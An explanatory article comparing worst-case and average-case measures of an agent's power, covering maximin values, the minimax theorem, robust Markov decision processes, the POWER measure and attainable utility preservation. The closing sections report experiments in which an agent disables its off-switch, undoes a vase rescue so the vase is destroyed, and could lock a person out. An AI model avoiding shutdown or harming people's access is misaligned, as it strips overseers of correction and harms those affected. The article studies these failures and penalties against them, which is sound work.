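# Guaranteed and attainable outcomes: worst-case and average-case measures of an agent's power

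## What is the difference between what an agent can guarantee and what it can attain?

In the formal literature, an agent's power is its ability to bring about what it wants. The agent can be a person, a firm or a piece of software, as long as it chooses among options and the result depends partly on something outside its control. Game theorists have long measured an agent's position by the result it can guarantee whatever others do. Artificial intelligence researchers often measure what the agent could achieve if the rest of the world behaved in a given way, averaged over many goals the agent might have. The two measures can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

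Suppose the agent picks a row of the table below while something else picks the column, and neither sees the other's pick before choosing. Each number measures how well the agent does.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 5 | 5 |
| **Risky** | 10 | 1 |

The agent can guarantee itself 5 by choosing the safe row, while the risky row guarantees only 1. If the left column is certain, the agent can attain 10, and if the right column is certain, it can attain 5. The guaranteed figure therefore depends only on the table, while the attainable figure also depends on what somebody else does. The attainable figure can also be calculated from probabilities. If left comes up with probability *q*, the risky row is worth 1 + 9*q* on average, which is better than the safe row when *q* exceeds 4/9. At even odds, the agent can attain an average of 5.5.

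### Options, outcomes and goals

A table like the one above is called an option table. Its rows are the agent's options and its columns are the opponent's, where the opponent is whoever or whatever determines the column, such as a rival, a colleague or the weather. Strictly speaking, the entries are outcomes. In the example, the safe row leads to outcome A in both columns, and the risky row leads to B on the left and C on the right. A goal is a function that gives every outcome a score. The numbers in the table come from a goal that scores A at 5, B at 10 and C at 1. An agent with a different goal would score the same outcomes differently.

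Keeping outcomes separate from scores lets us describe what an agent can do before asking what it wants. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an essay proposing a formal model of agency, uses possible worlds as the entries of the table, with no utilities. A set of worlds is ensurable if every entry in some row belongs to it. In one of the essay's examples, the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and the columns are rain and sun. The agent can ensure that it has an umbrella but not that it's sunny. Adding a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, weakens this guarantee. The most the agent can now ensure is that it has an umbrella or the meteor has struck, even though its choices are the same as before.

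An agent can sometimes raise its guarantee by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing among options at random with fixed probabilities. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the example of a penalty kick in their course slides *Maxmin Strategies*. A kicker who shoots left scores with probability 0.6 if the goalkeeper covers the left and 0.8 otherwise. A kicker who shoots right scores with probability 0.7 if the goalkeeper covers the right and 0.9 otherwise. Always shooting right guarantees a scoring probability of 0.7, while choosing a side by tossing a fair coin gives 0.75 whichever side the goalkeeper covers. Mixing doesn't raise the guarantee in the opening example, because putting any probability on the risky row lowers the expected result in the right-hand column below 5.

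The best score an agent can guarantee for a given goal is its security value, also known as the maximin value or safety level.

### The same picture over many steps

Most situations run over many steps. The standard model for them is the Markov decision process, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes in full. At each step the agent observes the current state and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

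A policy corresponds to a row of the option table, since it fixes in advance everything the agent will do. A Markov decision process has no columns. Littman points out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that other agents can only be part of the environment in such a process, with fixed behaviour. A Markov game adds the columns by letting a second agent act at every step. If that agent has only one action, the game reduces to a Markov decision process, and if there is only one state, it reduces to a table.

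Littman's experiment with a miniature game of soccer shows how far an agent's results against one opponent can be from what it can guarantee. One program learned as if its opponent were part of a fixed environment, practising against a player that moved at random. It won 99.4% of its completed games against the random player. Littman then froze its policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the frozen policy won none of roughly 5,500 games. Another program, trained on the worst-case criterion against a learner of the same design, won 99.3% against the random player and 37.5% against its own challenger. Perfect worst-case play would have broken even, but the training had not fully converged. Much of the reason for the first program's losses to its challenger is that the ordinary learning method looks for policies without any randomness, and in this game every such attack has a perfect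 defence.

These scores measure particular policies, not the power of a player. Both programs had the same moves on the same pitch, so both had the same security value, a draw, but one had learned a policy that didn't guarantee it.

### Two choices inside every measure

Anyone who defines a measure of power must decide what to assume about the opponent and, separately, how to treat the agent's goals.

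In a write-up of a project on power in multiplayer games, Jacob Stavrianos uses the example of a team working together to show that how well one member can expect to do, judged by that member's own goals, depends on the teammates. If the teammates do everything the member wants, the member can expect the best outcome in the payoff table. If they sabotage the work, the member can expect the worst case. Usually the teammates pursue their own aims, and Stavrianos then takes their strategies as given and looks for the member's best response.

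Economists who study freedom of choice ran into the same issue. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, objects that the usual approach lists a person's options and ignores everybody else's. In one example, a man walks in the forest every weekend to unwind. A new law lets his neighbours hunt there, and he stops going for fear of being shot, though he still has every option he had before. In the opposite case, a country lifts its ban on modern medicine. Only the doctors gain options, but their patients may live longer. Bervoets characterises two ways of ranking such situations for a person with one fixed preference: by the best outcome that person could reach, or by the best outcome that person can guarantee. Giving someone else a new option can never lower the best reachable outcome or raise the best guaranteed one, so the first criterion captures only the patient's gain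 and the second only the walker's loss.

When an agent has a single known goal, options it would never pick add nothing. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed that preferring larger sets of options can still make sense for someone uncertain about their own future tastes. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, reviews ways to handle several possible preferences. Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each one a probability and averaging the score of the best available option. Foster's own "effective freedom" ranking places one set of options above another only if it does at least as well under every possible preference and better under some.

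In Foster's example, a film fan named Kamala wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. One film scores 5 on a dance night and −5 on a fight night, and another scores −3 and 3. If both moods are equally likely, having a choice of both films is worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4, while either film alone averages 0. Arrow's average treats the two single films as equal, but Foster's effective freedom ranking leaves them unranked because each is better in one mood. Foster notes that a comparison by averages holds for every choice of probabilities exactly when the effective freedom ranking agrees with it.

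The grid below combines the two choices. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a measure called POWER for states of a Markov decision process. It is roughly the value an agent can attain from a state, averaged over goals and normalised.

| Opponent | One goal | Average over goals | All goals must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | Security value | Goal-averaged security value | At least as high a security value on every goal |
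| **Fixed** | Attainable value | POWER | At least as high an attainable value on every goal |
| **Random, with known odds** | Attainable value, as an expected score | POWER, with chance in the transitions | The same, with expected scores |
| **Helpful** | Best attainable value | Goal-averaged best attainable value | At least as high a best attainable value on every goal |

The usual contrast between "worst case" and "average case" compares the top-left cell of the grid with the POWER cell, which differ in both choices. When the two measures disagree, it is therefore hard to tell which choice caused the difference. Suppose one agent has only the safe row of the opening table and another has only the risky row. They score 5 and 1 against a hostile opponent, but 5 and 10 when the column is fixed at left. The goal is the same in both cases, so the ranking reverses only because the assumption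 about the opponent changes.

Suppose there is no opponent, and one agent can bring about only A while another can choose freely between B and C. The agent confined to A does better on a goal that scores A at 1 and everything else at 0. The agent with the choice does better on average over a distribution of goals that treats the three outcomes alike. Caution about opponents has nothing to do with this result, since neither agent faces one.

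"Worst case" is ambiguous because an agent can also be pessimistic about what it will want. In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon prove that if a preference always ranks a menu at least as high as each of its subsets, it can be represented as extreme pessimism about one's own future tastes. Under that kind of pessimism, Kamala's two films would count for 3, her score in the less rewarding mood, even though no one is working against her.

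A measure can also make one assumption about the opponent when the agent plans and another when the agent's power is scored. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design a measure for a robot to assess the power of the people around it. The robot models each person as planning for the worst action that the robot has not ruled out by some commitment. It then scores that person's power by the probability of reaching each goal under the robot's actual policy. Heitzig and Potham include the pessimistic planning to give the robot a reason to make commitments, and don't defend it as realistic. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), instead takes a model of human behaviour as given. Both versions add up attainment over many goals and take a logarithm, so a person who can choose with certainty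 among *k* separate goals has log₂ *k* bits of power.

### Averaging over goals in the simplest case

Averaging over goals requires a probability distribution over them. The simplest gives each outcome its own score, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can bring about any one of *k* outcomes will pick the one with the highest score, so its average score is the expected maximum of *k* draws.

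The probability that a single draw falls at or below some number *x* is *x*. All *k* draws fall at or below *x* with probability *x*^*k*, which makes the density of the maximum *k* · *x*^(*k*−1). Its expected value is the integral from 0 to 1 of *x* · *k* · *x*^(*k*−1), and that comes to

*k*/(*k* + 1).

The expected maximum is 1/2 with one outcome, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Turner and colleagues get the first two values as the POWER of a dead-end state and of a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places. Moving from *k* outcomes to *k* + 1 adds 1/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)), so a second outcome adds 1/6 and a tenth only 1/110. By symmetry, the expected minimum of *k* draws is 1/(*k* + 1), which is the agent's average result when it has a single option and a hostile opponent picks among *k* results.

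For the opening table with random scores on A, B and C, the rule gives the middle entries of the grid. If the column is fixed at left, the agent chooses between A and B and averages 2/3. The average is the same if the column is fixed at right. A helpful opponent lets the agent reach any of the three outcomes, which raises the average to 3/4. A hostile opponent who knows the agent's goal makes the risky row yield the worse of B and C, so the agent gets the better of that outcome and A, and averages 7/12, or about 0.58.

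A hostile opponent can hold the agent to a lower average when it knows the agent's goal. Without knowing the goal, the opponent can do no better than choose between the columns by tossing a fair coin, and the agent then averages 31/48, about 0.65. The goal-averaged security value in the grid is lower, at 7/12, about 0.58, because there the opponent can respond to each goal separately.

All these averages depend on the distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if all the probability is on a goal that rewards only being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. The uniform distribution avoids favouring particular outcomes, but it is sensitive to how finely the world is divided into outcomes. An agent whose only option is to paint a door averages 1/2. If "red door" and "blue door" are listed as separate outcomes and the agent can choose the colour, it averages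 2/3.

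## How is guaranteed value defined and computed?

The security value for a single goal doesn't change if an outcome is split into several outcomes with the same score. It depends on whether the agent may randomise, who moves first and what the opponent knows.

### Randomising and the minimax theorem

Without randomising, the agent looks for the lowest score in each row and picks the row where that lowest score is highest. If *u*(*a*, *e*) is the score when the agent picks row *a* and the opponent picks column *e*, the security value is

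max over *a* of min over *e* of *u*(*a*, *e*).

With mixed strategies, the agent gives each row a probability *x*(*a*), so each column has an expected score, Σ *x*(*a*) · *u*(*a*, *e*). The security value is then the highest expected score the agent can guarantee whichever column the opponent picks. An opponent who knows the mixture gains nothing by randomising in reply, since an average of the columns' expected scores can't be lower than the lowest of them. Finding the best mixture is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even for large tables.

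Matching pennies shows how much randomising can add to an agent's guaranteed value. Two players each put down a coin, and the agent wins if the coins show the same side.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 1 |

Both rows contain a 0, so without randomising the agent can guarantee only a payoff of 0. If it chooses its row by tossing a fair coin, it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does.

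The opponent can do the same calculation from its own side and ask how low it can hold the agent. Without randomising it can't keep the agent below 1, because both columns contain a 1. By tossing its own coin, it holds the agent to 1/2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations always agree in a finite table if both sides may randomise. This is the minimax theorem. Writing *y* for the opponent's mixture and *u*(*x*, *y*) for the expected score,

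max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

In the penalty kick described earlier, the kicker can guarantee 0.75, and the goalkeeper can hold the kicker to exactly that value by covering the left a quarter of the time.

The left side can't exceed the right, because the agent does at least as well when it can reply to the opponent's mixture as when it must commit first. Now suppose the agent can't guarantee some level *v*. Each of its mixtures produces a list of expected scores, one for each column, and these lists form a convex set. No list in the set has every entry at *v* or above, so a flat surface separates the set from the region where all entries are at least *v*. The coefficients of that surface, scaled to add up to 1, give a mixture of columns that gives every row an expected score below *v*. The opponent can therefore keep the agent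 below any level the agent can't guarantee, so the two sides are equal.

An agent playing its best mixture can therefore announce the probabilities in advance without lowering its guarantee, as long as it keeps the result of the random draw secret.

### "Can guarantee" and "cannot be prevented"

Two ideas of power coincide in the minimax theorem, and they come apart in games with more players. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, asked what a coalition of players can obtain for its members when each member has a separate payoff. He gave two answers:

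- A coalition is α-effective for a list of payoffs if it has one joint strategy, possibly randomised, that gives every member at least the listed amount whatever the outsiders do.
- A coalition is β-effective for the list if it has a suitable reply to every strategy of the outsiders, though the reply may differ from one strategy to another.

In the α case the coalition can guarantee the payoffs, and in the β case the outsiders can't prevent the coalition from getting them. Aumann points out that this is the difference between a maxmin and a minmax, so the two cases are equivalent in two-person games by von Neumann's theorem.

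His example with three players shows the gap. Players 1 and 2 form a coalition with two joint options, and player 3 has two options of its own. For each of player 3's options, a different coalition option gives both members 0, and the remaining one gives one member 1 and the other −1. A coalition that knows player 3's strategy can always reply so that both members get at least 0. If it must commit first, any mixture of its options puts some probability on the wrong one for at least one of player 3's choices, and one member's expected payoff is then below 0.

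The minimax theorem doesn't close this gap because the coalition needs two scores to be high at once. If the members cared only about their total, every cell would be worth 0 and the gap would disappear. A single agent that had to satisfy two goals at once would face the same problem as the coalition.

Aumann found α-effectiveness more straightforward at first sight but suspected that β-effectiveness might matter more, and he supported this with a result about endlessly repeated games. The core of a game is the set of payoffs to which no coalition can object. When β-effectiveness determines what a coalition can obtain, the core of the single game contains exactly the payoffs from which no coalition can gain by breaking away in the repeated game. Over many rounds, a coalition can learn how the outsiders play and adapt.

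### Order of moves and the opponent's knowledge

Suppose an agent picks one of three outcomes, and its goal gives each an independent score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A blocker forbids one outcome, and the agent scores 0 if it picks that one. Without a blocker, the agent picks the best of the three and scores 3/4 on average.

If the agent must move first and the blocker sees its choice, the blocker forbids that choice and the agent always gets 0. If the blocker moves first and knows the agent's goal, it forbids the agent's favourite outcome. The agent then takes the second-best outcome, which averages 1/2 because it is the middle of three uniform draws. If the blocker moves first without knowing the goal, it can do no better than forbid an outcome arbitrarily, so the agent gets the better of two random scores, which averages 2/3.

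Both sides may also have to move at the same time. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the blocker knows them. The agent's best mixture picks the 0.9 outcome with probability 0.4 and the 0.6 outcome with probability 0.6. Its expected score is 0.36 if the blocker forbids either of these, and higher if the blocker forbids the third. The blocker can limit the agent to 0.36 by forbidding the 0.9 outcome with probability 0.6 and the 0.6 outcome with probability 0.4. Averaged over all goals, the agent's guarantee is about 0.31. If the blocker doesn't know the goal, the agent picks its favourite outcome, which has an average score of 3/4 and is allowed two times in three, so the agent averages 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

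| | Blocker knows the goal | Blocker doesn't know the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent moves first, in view** | 0 | 0 |
| **Both move at once** | about 0.31 | 1/2 |
| **Blocker moves first, in view** | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In every cell, the agent has the same three outcomes and the blocker can forbid one of them. Each number is the agent's score against a blocker that does all it can to lower that score. "The worst case" could mean any of these numbers, so its definition must specify the order of moves and what the blocker knows.

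The order of moves changes the option table. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) illustrates this with a version of the umbrella example where the agent sees the weather before deciding. The agent chooses among four rules instead of two actions: always carry an umbrella, never carry one, carry one only in rain, or carry one only in sun. It can therefore ensure that it has an umbrella exactly when it rains, which it couldn't do without seeing the weather. Similarly, if the agent sees the ban before picking an outcome, the table has 27 rows, one for each way of assigning a pick to each of the three bans. If the blocker sees the pick first, the table has 27 columns.

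Knowing the goal only lets the opponent respond to each goal separately, as in the opening example. It doesn't change the table.

### Ensurable sets

A set of outcomes is ensurable if it contains every outcome in some row, so ensurable sets describe guarantees without using scores. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that an ensurable set stays ensurable when outcomes are added to it, when the agent gains options, or when the opponent loses options.

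Ensurable sets are enough to compare guarantees when the agent doesn't randomise. If two finite tables, C and D, have outcomes from the same list, then every set ensurable in C is also ensurable in D exactly when, for every goal, D's security value is at least as high as C's.

For one direction, suppose every set ensurable in C is ensurable in D, and take any goal. Let *v* be C's security value for that goal, and let *S* be the set of outcomes that score at least *v*. Some row of C guarantees *v*, so all its outcomes are in *S*. This makes *S* ensurable in C and therefore in D. So some row of D has all its outcomes in *S*, and that row guarantees at least *v*.

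For the other direction, suppose D's security value is at least C's for every goal, and take a set *S* that is ensurable in C. Consider the goal that scores outcomes in *S* at 1 and all others at 0. C's security value for this goal is 1, so D's is also 1. Some row of D therefore contains only outcomes in *S*, so *S* is ensurable in D.

This gives a practical test for the strictest comparison against a hostile opponent, in which all goals must agree. We can run it without going through the goals, by checking that for each row of C, D has a row whose outcomes all appear in that row of C. Garrabrant's own comparison of agents, which uses maps between tables, called morphisms, is stricter.

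Logicians study the same sets and call them powers. In *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra*, van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist compare two games with outcomes P, Q and R. In one, Ann either takes P or lets Bob choose between Q and R. In the other, Bob moves first and decides whether Ann will choose between P and Q or between P and R. In both games, Ann can either ensure P or ensure that the result is Q or R. So for any goal, her security value is the same in both games. It is the score of P or the lower of the scores of Q and R, whichever is higher. Moving second doesn't raise her security value, although it raised the agent's average from 0 to 1/2 in the blocking example.

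The two games still differ in a way that ensurable sets don't capture. In the game where Bob moves first, Ann has a strategy that leaves him to decide between exactly P and Q, but she has no such strategy in the other game. For cases where it matters what both players can bring about, van Benthem and colleagues propose a finer comparison based on the exact set of outcomes each strategy leaves open.

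In finite games where each player sees all earlier moves, for every set of outcomes, either the agent can guarantee a result in the set or the opponent can guarantee a result outside it. Logicians call this property determinacy. It means that the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent can't prevent, even without randomising. Van Benthem and colleagues show that determinacy can fail if players don't see each other's moves. In matching pennies, for example, the agent can't ensure that the coins match, and the opponent can't ensure that they differ.

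Matching pennies also shows why the equivalence proved above requires that nobody randomises. The game has two outcomes, "match" and "differ", and the only ensurable set contains both. This remains true if we remove the tails row, so that the agent must always play heads. But if "match" scores 1 and "differ" scores 0, an agent with both rows can guarantee an expected score of 1/2 by tossing its coin, while an agent with only the heads row can guarantee only 0. The ensurable sets are the same in both cases because they describe which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

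### Guarantees over many steps

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, extended the security value to play over many steps. His games have the same structure as the Markov games described earlier, with both players choosing actions at the same time. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's as the first general dynamic model of a game.

The method reduces the whole future to a single table. Start with a guess *v*(*s*′) for the value of every state. In state *s*, the table entry for the agent's action *a* and the opponent's action *b* is the immediate reward *r* plus the expected value of the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1. If the guesses are right, the security value of this table, with randomising, is the value of state *s*:

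*v*(*s*) = val [ *r*(*s*, *a*, *b*) + γ · Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) · *v*(*s*′) ].

Here "val" is the security value of the table inside the brackets, *p* is the probability of moving to *s*′, and the sum runs over all next states. Each round of applying the equation to every state reduces the largest error in the guesses to at most γ times its previous size, because changing each entry of a table by at most some amount changes its security value by no more than that amount.

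For example, suppose the agent plays matching pennies until it wins once. A win is worth 1, and each round of delay multiplies its worth by 0.9. The table has 1 where the coins match and 0.9*v* where they differ. Both players do best by tossing their coins, so *v* = (1 + 0.9*v*)/2, which gives *v* = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Applying the equation repeatedly, starting from a guess of 0, gives 0.5, then 0.725, then about 0.83. Without randomising, the agent can guarantee only 0, because an opponent who can predict its choices can always prevent a win.

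Shapley assumed that play eventually ends, while *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* gives an algorithm for play that goes on forever. In *Stochastic games have a value*, Mertens and Neyman (1982) proved that a value exists even without discounting when there are finitely many states and actions.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

An agent may want a guarantee even if nobody is working against it. It might know the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process only roughly and want a policy that does well under all the probabilities it considers possible. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game against an adversary, often called Nature, who picks the transition probabilities *P* from a set of possibilities so as to make the agent's return as low as possible. The recursion resembles Shapley's:

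*v*(*s*) = max over π of min over *P* of Σ π(*a*) · *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · [ *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ · *v*(*s*′) ],

where π is the agent's mixture of actions in state *s*, and the sum runs over actions and next states.

The equation finds the worst *P* for each state separately. This is correct if the adversary can choose the probabilities in one state independently of those in another, a condition called rectangularity. The equation can give the wrong answer if the same unknown quantity affects several states.

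One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and a single unknown probability *p* that affects both. Only the first move earns anything. In one state, the agent's best action is worth 1 − *p*. In the other, the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble worth 2*p* − 1. An adversary that could set *p* separately in each state would choose 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the recursion gives both states a value of 0. But *p* has to be the same in both. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either state, and accepts the gamble half the time when it's available. Its expected reward is

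(1 − *p*)/2 + (2*p* − 1)/4 = 1/4,

whatever the value of *p*. The recursion therefore understates what the agent can guarantee, because it allows the adversary a combination of choices that isn't really possible.

Grand-Clément proves that this problem is general. For any closed set of possible probabilities, the recursion gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting point exactly when the set, enlarged to include all averages of its members, lets the adversary choose separately at each state. There's a similar result for policies. In the example, an agent that starts in the state with the gamble does best to refuse it, while an agent that might start in either state should sometimes accept. If the set of possible probabilities already contains all averages of its members, every choice of rewards and discount factor has a policy that is best from every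 starting point only when the adversary can choose separately at each state.

Without this separation, finding the worst case can be very hard even for a single fixed policy. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, which can be pictured as a traveller moving between towns on one-way roads. The traveller makes no decisions and earns 1 on each visit home. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities leading into each town must add up to 1, just like those leading out, so the choices at different towns are linked. To keep the traveller away from home as long as possible, the adversary would need a route that passes through every town exactly once before returning. Finding the worst case therefore involves deciding whether such a route exists, a standard NP-hard problem for which no efficient general method is known. According to *Best-Effort Policies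 for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), this difficulty is why researchers commonly assume rectangularity.

How hard these problems are to solve depends on which choices the adversary can make separately. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that it is possible to check efficiently whether a given deterministic policy guarantees a given return when the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action, subject to linear constraints. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard if the adversary must pick the costs for all states together from a finite list, even if it can choose transitions separately.

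### What the adversary sees and what the agent can learn

As in the blocking example, the order of moves matters in these models. Grand-Clément distinguishes adversaries by what they see before setting the probabilities for each step. If the adversary sees both the state and the agent's action, the agent gains nothing by randomising. If it sees only the state, the agent may have to randomise, and the best probabilities can be irrational. In one example with two states and whole-number rewards, the best probability for one of the agent's actions is √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

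An adversary that must choose before seeing the state is weaker still, and the agent's best policy may then change over time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent that changes its mixture after the first step can guarantee 5/16, while the best unchanging policy guarantees 3/10.

Guaranteed value also depends on whether the adversary can change its choice later. Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to repeated matching pennies. On every second step, the agent picks one of two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the adversary decides at the start which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always tosses a coin gets an expected return of about 2.37. An agent with a memory can toss a coin once, see where it ends up, and from then on always take the action that leads to the good state. This guarantees an expected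 return of about 4.29, close to the 4.74 it would get if it had known the right action from the start.

The agent loses this advantage if the adversary can choose again on every visit, because past results no longer help predict future ones. It also loses the advantage if the adversary can make both actions lead to the good state half the time, because there is nothing to learn. In either case the guarantee falls back to 2.37.

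Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worked out whether the recursion holds under 36 combinations of assumptions about the agent and the adversary. In all of them, the adversary can at least choose separately at each state. The combinations differ in how much of the past each side can use, whether the agent can randomise and what kinds of choices the adversary has. The recursion fails in five cases, in which the agent can use information about the past or the current time that the adversary can't, and so may learn something about how the adversary behaves. Wang and colleagues advise modellers to choose the adversary's powers to fit the application, since an overly strong adversary leads to needlessly cautious policies.

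Learning has an even larger effect when the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited time. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) considers an agent that remembers the past and an adversary that must fix its choice at the start. It assumes that no mistake can permanently cut the agent off from the states that matter in the long run. The agent can then spend as long as it needs learning what the adversary chose without lowering its long-run average, so it can guarantee the same average as if the adversary had revealed its choice before play began. This means the agent can guarantee any average that the adversary cannot prevent, even when the recursion gives a lower figure.

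## How is attainable value averaged over goals?

If everything outside the agent behaves in a fixed way, the agent's best result depends only on its goal. In a Markov decision process, a goal is a reward function *R* that gives each state a reward. The attainable value *V*(*s*, *R*) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards the agent can collect from state *s*. Turner and colleagues draw *R* from a probability distribution over reward functions and call the mean of *V*(*s*, *R*) the average optimal value of *s*. They base this measure on a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

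POWER corrects the average in two ways:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ *V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*) ],

where E is the average over goals and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

### From average optimal value to POWER

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent collects the reward for its present state whatever it does next. Suppose γ is 0.5. One state has a reward of 1 under every goal but leads only to a dead end, while another has a reward of 0 under every goal but lets the agent settle in either of two places. The dead end and the two places have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. The average optimal value is 1.5 for the state with no choices and 2/3 for the state with a choice. Subtracting the present reward lowers the first figure to 1/2 and leaves the second at 2/3, so the state with a choice then has the higher value.

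The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent stuck in a dead end with reward *r* collects *r*/(1 − γ) in total, which averages 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99. POWER leaves out the present reward, and the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is an average reward per future step, on the same scale as the rewards themselves.

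Turner and colleagues work out three cases with independent uniform rewards. In the dead end, all future rewards equal the reward of that one state, so POWER is 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it picks the better of the two, and POWER is 2/3. In the third case, the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. It gets the better of the two rewards on every odd-numbered step and the reward of its starting state on every even-numbered step, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

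| State | Average optimal value (γ = 0.9) | POWER (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dead end** | 5 | 0.50 |
| **Can stay or make return visits** | 5.79 | 0.59 |
| **Can settle in either of two states** | 6.5 | 0.67 |

The discount factor affects POWER only in the middle row. POWER there is close to 2/3 for an agent that cares mostly about the next step, because a short visit is enough. For a very patient agent, POWER falls to 7/12.

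The POWER of a state can't exceed the highest reward available in any state of the process, averaged over goals. It equals this limit if the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. Turner and colleagues also prove that if the agent can go back and forth between two states in single steps, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.99 this is at most 0.01, so for a patient agent, only moves that are hard to undo can change POWER by much.

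*V*(*s*, *R*) is the value of the best policy, even if the agent doesn't know that policy. Turner and colleagues note that one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, though it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, going left leads to two final states that are easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. If the agent hasn't found the two rare actions, the variant is still 2/3 on the left but 1/2 on the right.

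An agent doesn't always do best by moving to the state with more POWER. In another of their examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can settle in any of three places. Another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, which is on a more direct route to two of those places. With probability 2/3, the agent's favourite place is one of those two, and moving to the state with more POWER is a detour.

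### Penalising changes in attainable value

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use attainable values to limit an agent's side effects. Their concern is a designer who gives an agent the wrong reward function and corrects it later, when the agent may already have done something irreversible. The designer can't list every kind of damage in advance. Under their method, attainable utility preservation, the agent instead pays a penalty for changing its own ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. For an action *a* in state *s*,

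penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing) |.

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the attainable value for auxiliary goal *i* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then does its best for that goal. "Nothing" is the action of doing nothing for one step, and the sum runs over the auxiliary goals. The agent divides the penalty by the total attainable value of doing nothing, then maximises its task reward minus λ times this scaled penalty. The designer picks λ to set how cautious the agent should be.

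Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with attainable values of 6, 4 and 10 if the agent does nothing and 3, 5 and 10 if it acts. The penalty is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, or 0.2 after dividing by 20. Because the formula adds absolute changes, gains on some goals don't cancel losses on others. An action that raises one value by 3 and lowers another by 3 has a penalty of 6, even though the average over the goals doesn't change.

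The penalty covers gains in attainable value as well as losses because the designer must be able to correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that avoids shutdown ends up with higher attainable values than if it had done nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. An agent with the full penalty and a model of its environment behaved well in all five. An agent penalised only for losses behaved well in four but disabled its off-switch in the fifth.

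The point of comparison also matters. When the penalty measured change from the starting state, the agent interfered with a pallet that was already moving when it arrived. When the penalty measured change from a world where the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on avoids both problems, but looking only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. In one example, the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Waiting a step is worth 249, since the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. The successful agent in the experiments avoided this by comparing, over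 nine steps, the results of acting once and then doing nothing with the results of doing nothing throughout.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats the penalty and POWER as parts of one inquiry into how pursuing one goal affects an agent's ability to pursue others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) computes the penalty from the agent's beliefs and places it above the task in a strict ranking of objectives, so no amount of task reward can compensate for a higher penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the method protects only the agent's own options. An agent that locks somebody out of a room and keeps the key can still bring about almost everything it could before, including that person's return, so it incurs only a small penalty even though the person has lost access.

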